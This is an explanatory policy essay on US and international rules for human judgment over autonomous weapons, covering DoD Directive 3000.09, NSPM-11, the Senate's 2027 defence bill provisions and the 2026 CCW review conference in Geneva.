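The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people, including some officers, have taken this to mean that a person must approve each attack. In 2021, an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. The 2023 revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ARI adds that an officer can satisfy it by approving a recommendation she has only scanned.

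The directive mentions time in two provisions, but neither guarantees a person a minimum time to decide. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the period its commander intended must stop or ask for input. Certain defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, including operator-supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This exemption follows the same logic as ARI's, since the enemy sets the deadline.

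NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026, 90 days, to update the directive, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The order also requires a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. The paper argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then also cover software that only nominates targets, which DiNapoli wants too.

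Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned the deadline in a letter that June. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might cause accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Allies might then withdraw American access to their bases or airspace.

The White House order requires AI to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. A commander who stops using faulty software after a mistaken strike could arguably meet that definition. The order sets no minimum time for human judgment.

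NSPM-11 also limits suppliers by telling agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Anthropic had earlier refused contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions". One can fairly argue that elected governments, not companies, should set such limits, but that makes the government's own rules more important.

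Recent Pentagon rules that set firm time limits usually set maximums. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the delivery of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo covers getting equipment to troops and does not change the rules for using it. Still, requiring officials to explain every refusal gives them a reason to approve requests.

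### The Senate's provisions for 2027

Congress could set a more exact standard than the directive's vague phrase. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill. The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

The draft requires that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and switch to manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The draft forbids the use of AI and autonomous systems for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association.

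Those provisions would legally require abort windows and audit records, but they don't set a minimum review time or limit how many targets an officer may handle. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft forbids using AI to plan attacks without human judgment but doesn't describe what that judgment would look like. An officer with a stop button, a full log and two seconds to decide could apparently satisfy the draft. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also identifies important gaps in the protection of civilians.

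Testing could be another weak point. The draft tasks the Pentagon's test office with checking that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems, so a smaller staff would have more systems to test.

Much of the text comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and some from one by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law. They think it would effectively override the rewrite that Trump ordered, because the Pentagon could not remove people from the kill chain. This is probably an overstatement, since the directive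 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The duty to allow supervision and intervention would at least keep a person on the loop, if that person had time to act.

Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct over Iran, but the committee approved it by 18 votes to 9. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's November briefing, records that a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed in July, with 50 votes for and 46 against. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and the final text still seemed unsettled in early December.

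If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so he could reintroduce his provisions. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command may well begin work before Congress has agreed on what human judgment requires.

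### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. After more than ten years of discussion, they gave a group of government experts until 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, the Turkish news outlet Anews reports.

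The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate one immediately, as 163 states had urged in a UN resolution the month before. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrictions on all others.

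The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, so the experts start without one. American policy classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets. The choice of definition will determine how far a legal instrument covers hurried decisions. The ICRC's earlier proposals would limit how long an autonomous weapon may operate, but they would not guarantee a person time to decide. A definition limited to weapons that attack without further human action would not cover an officer who approves a decision-support system's recommendation every 20 seconds.
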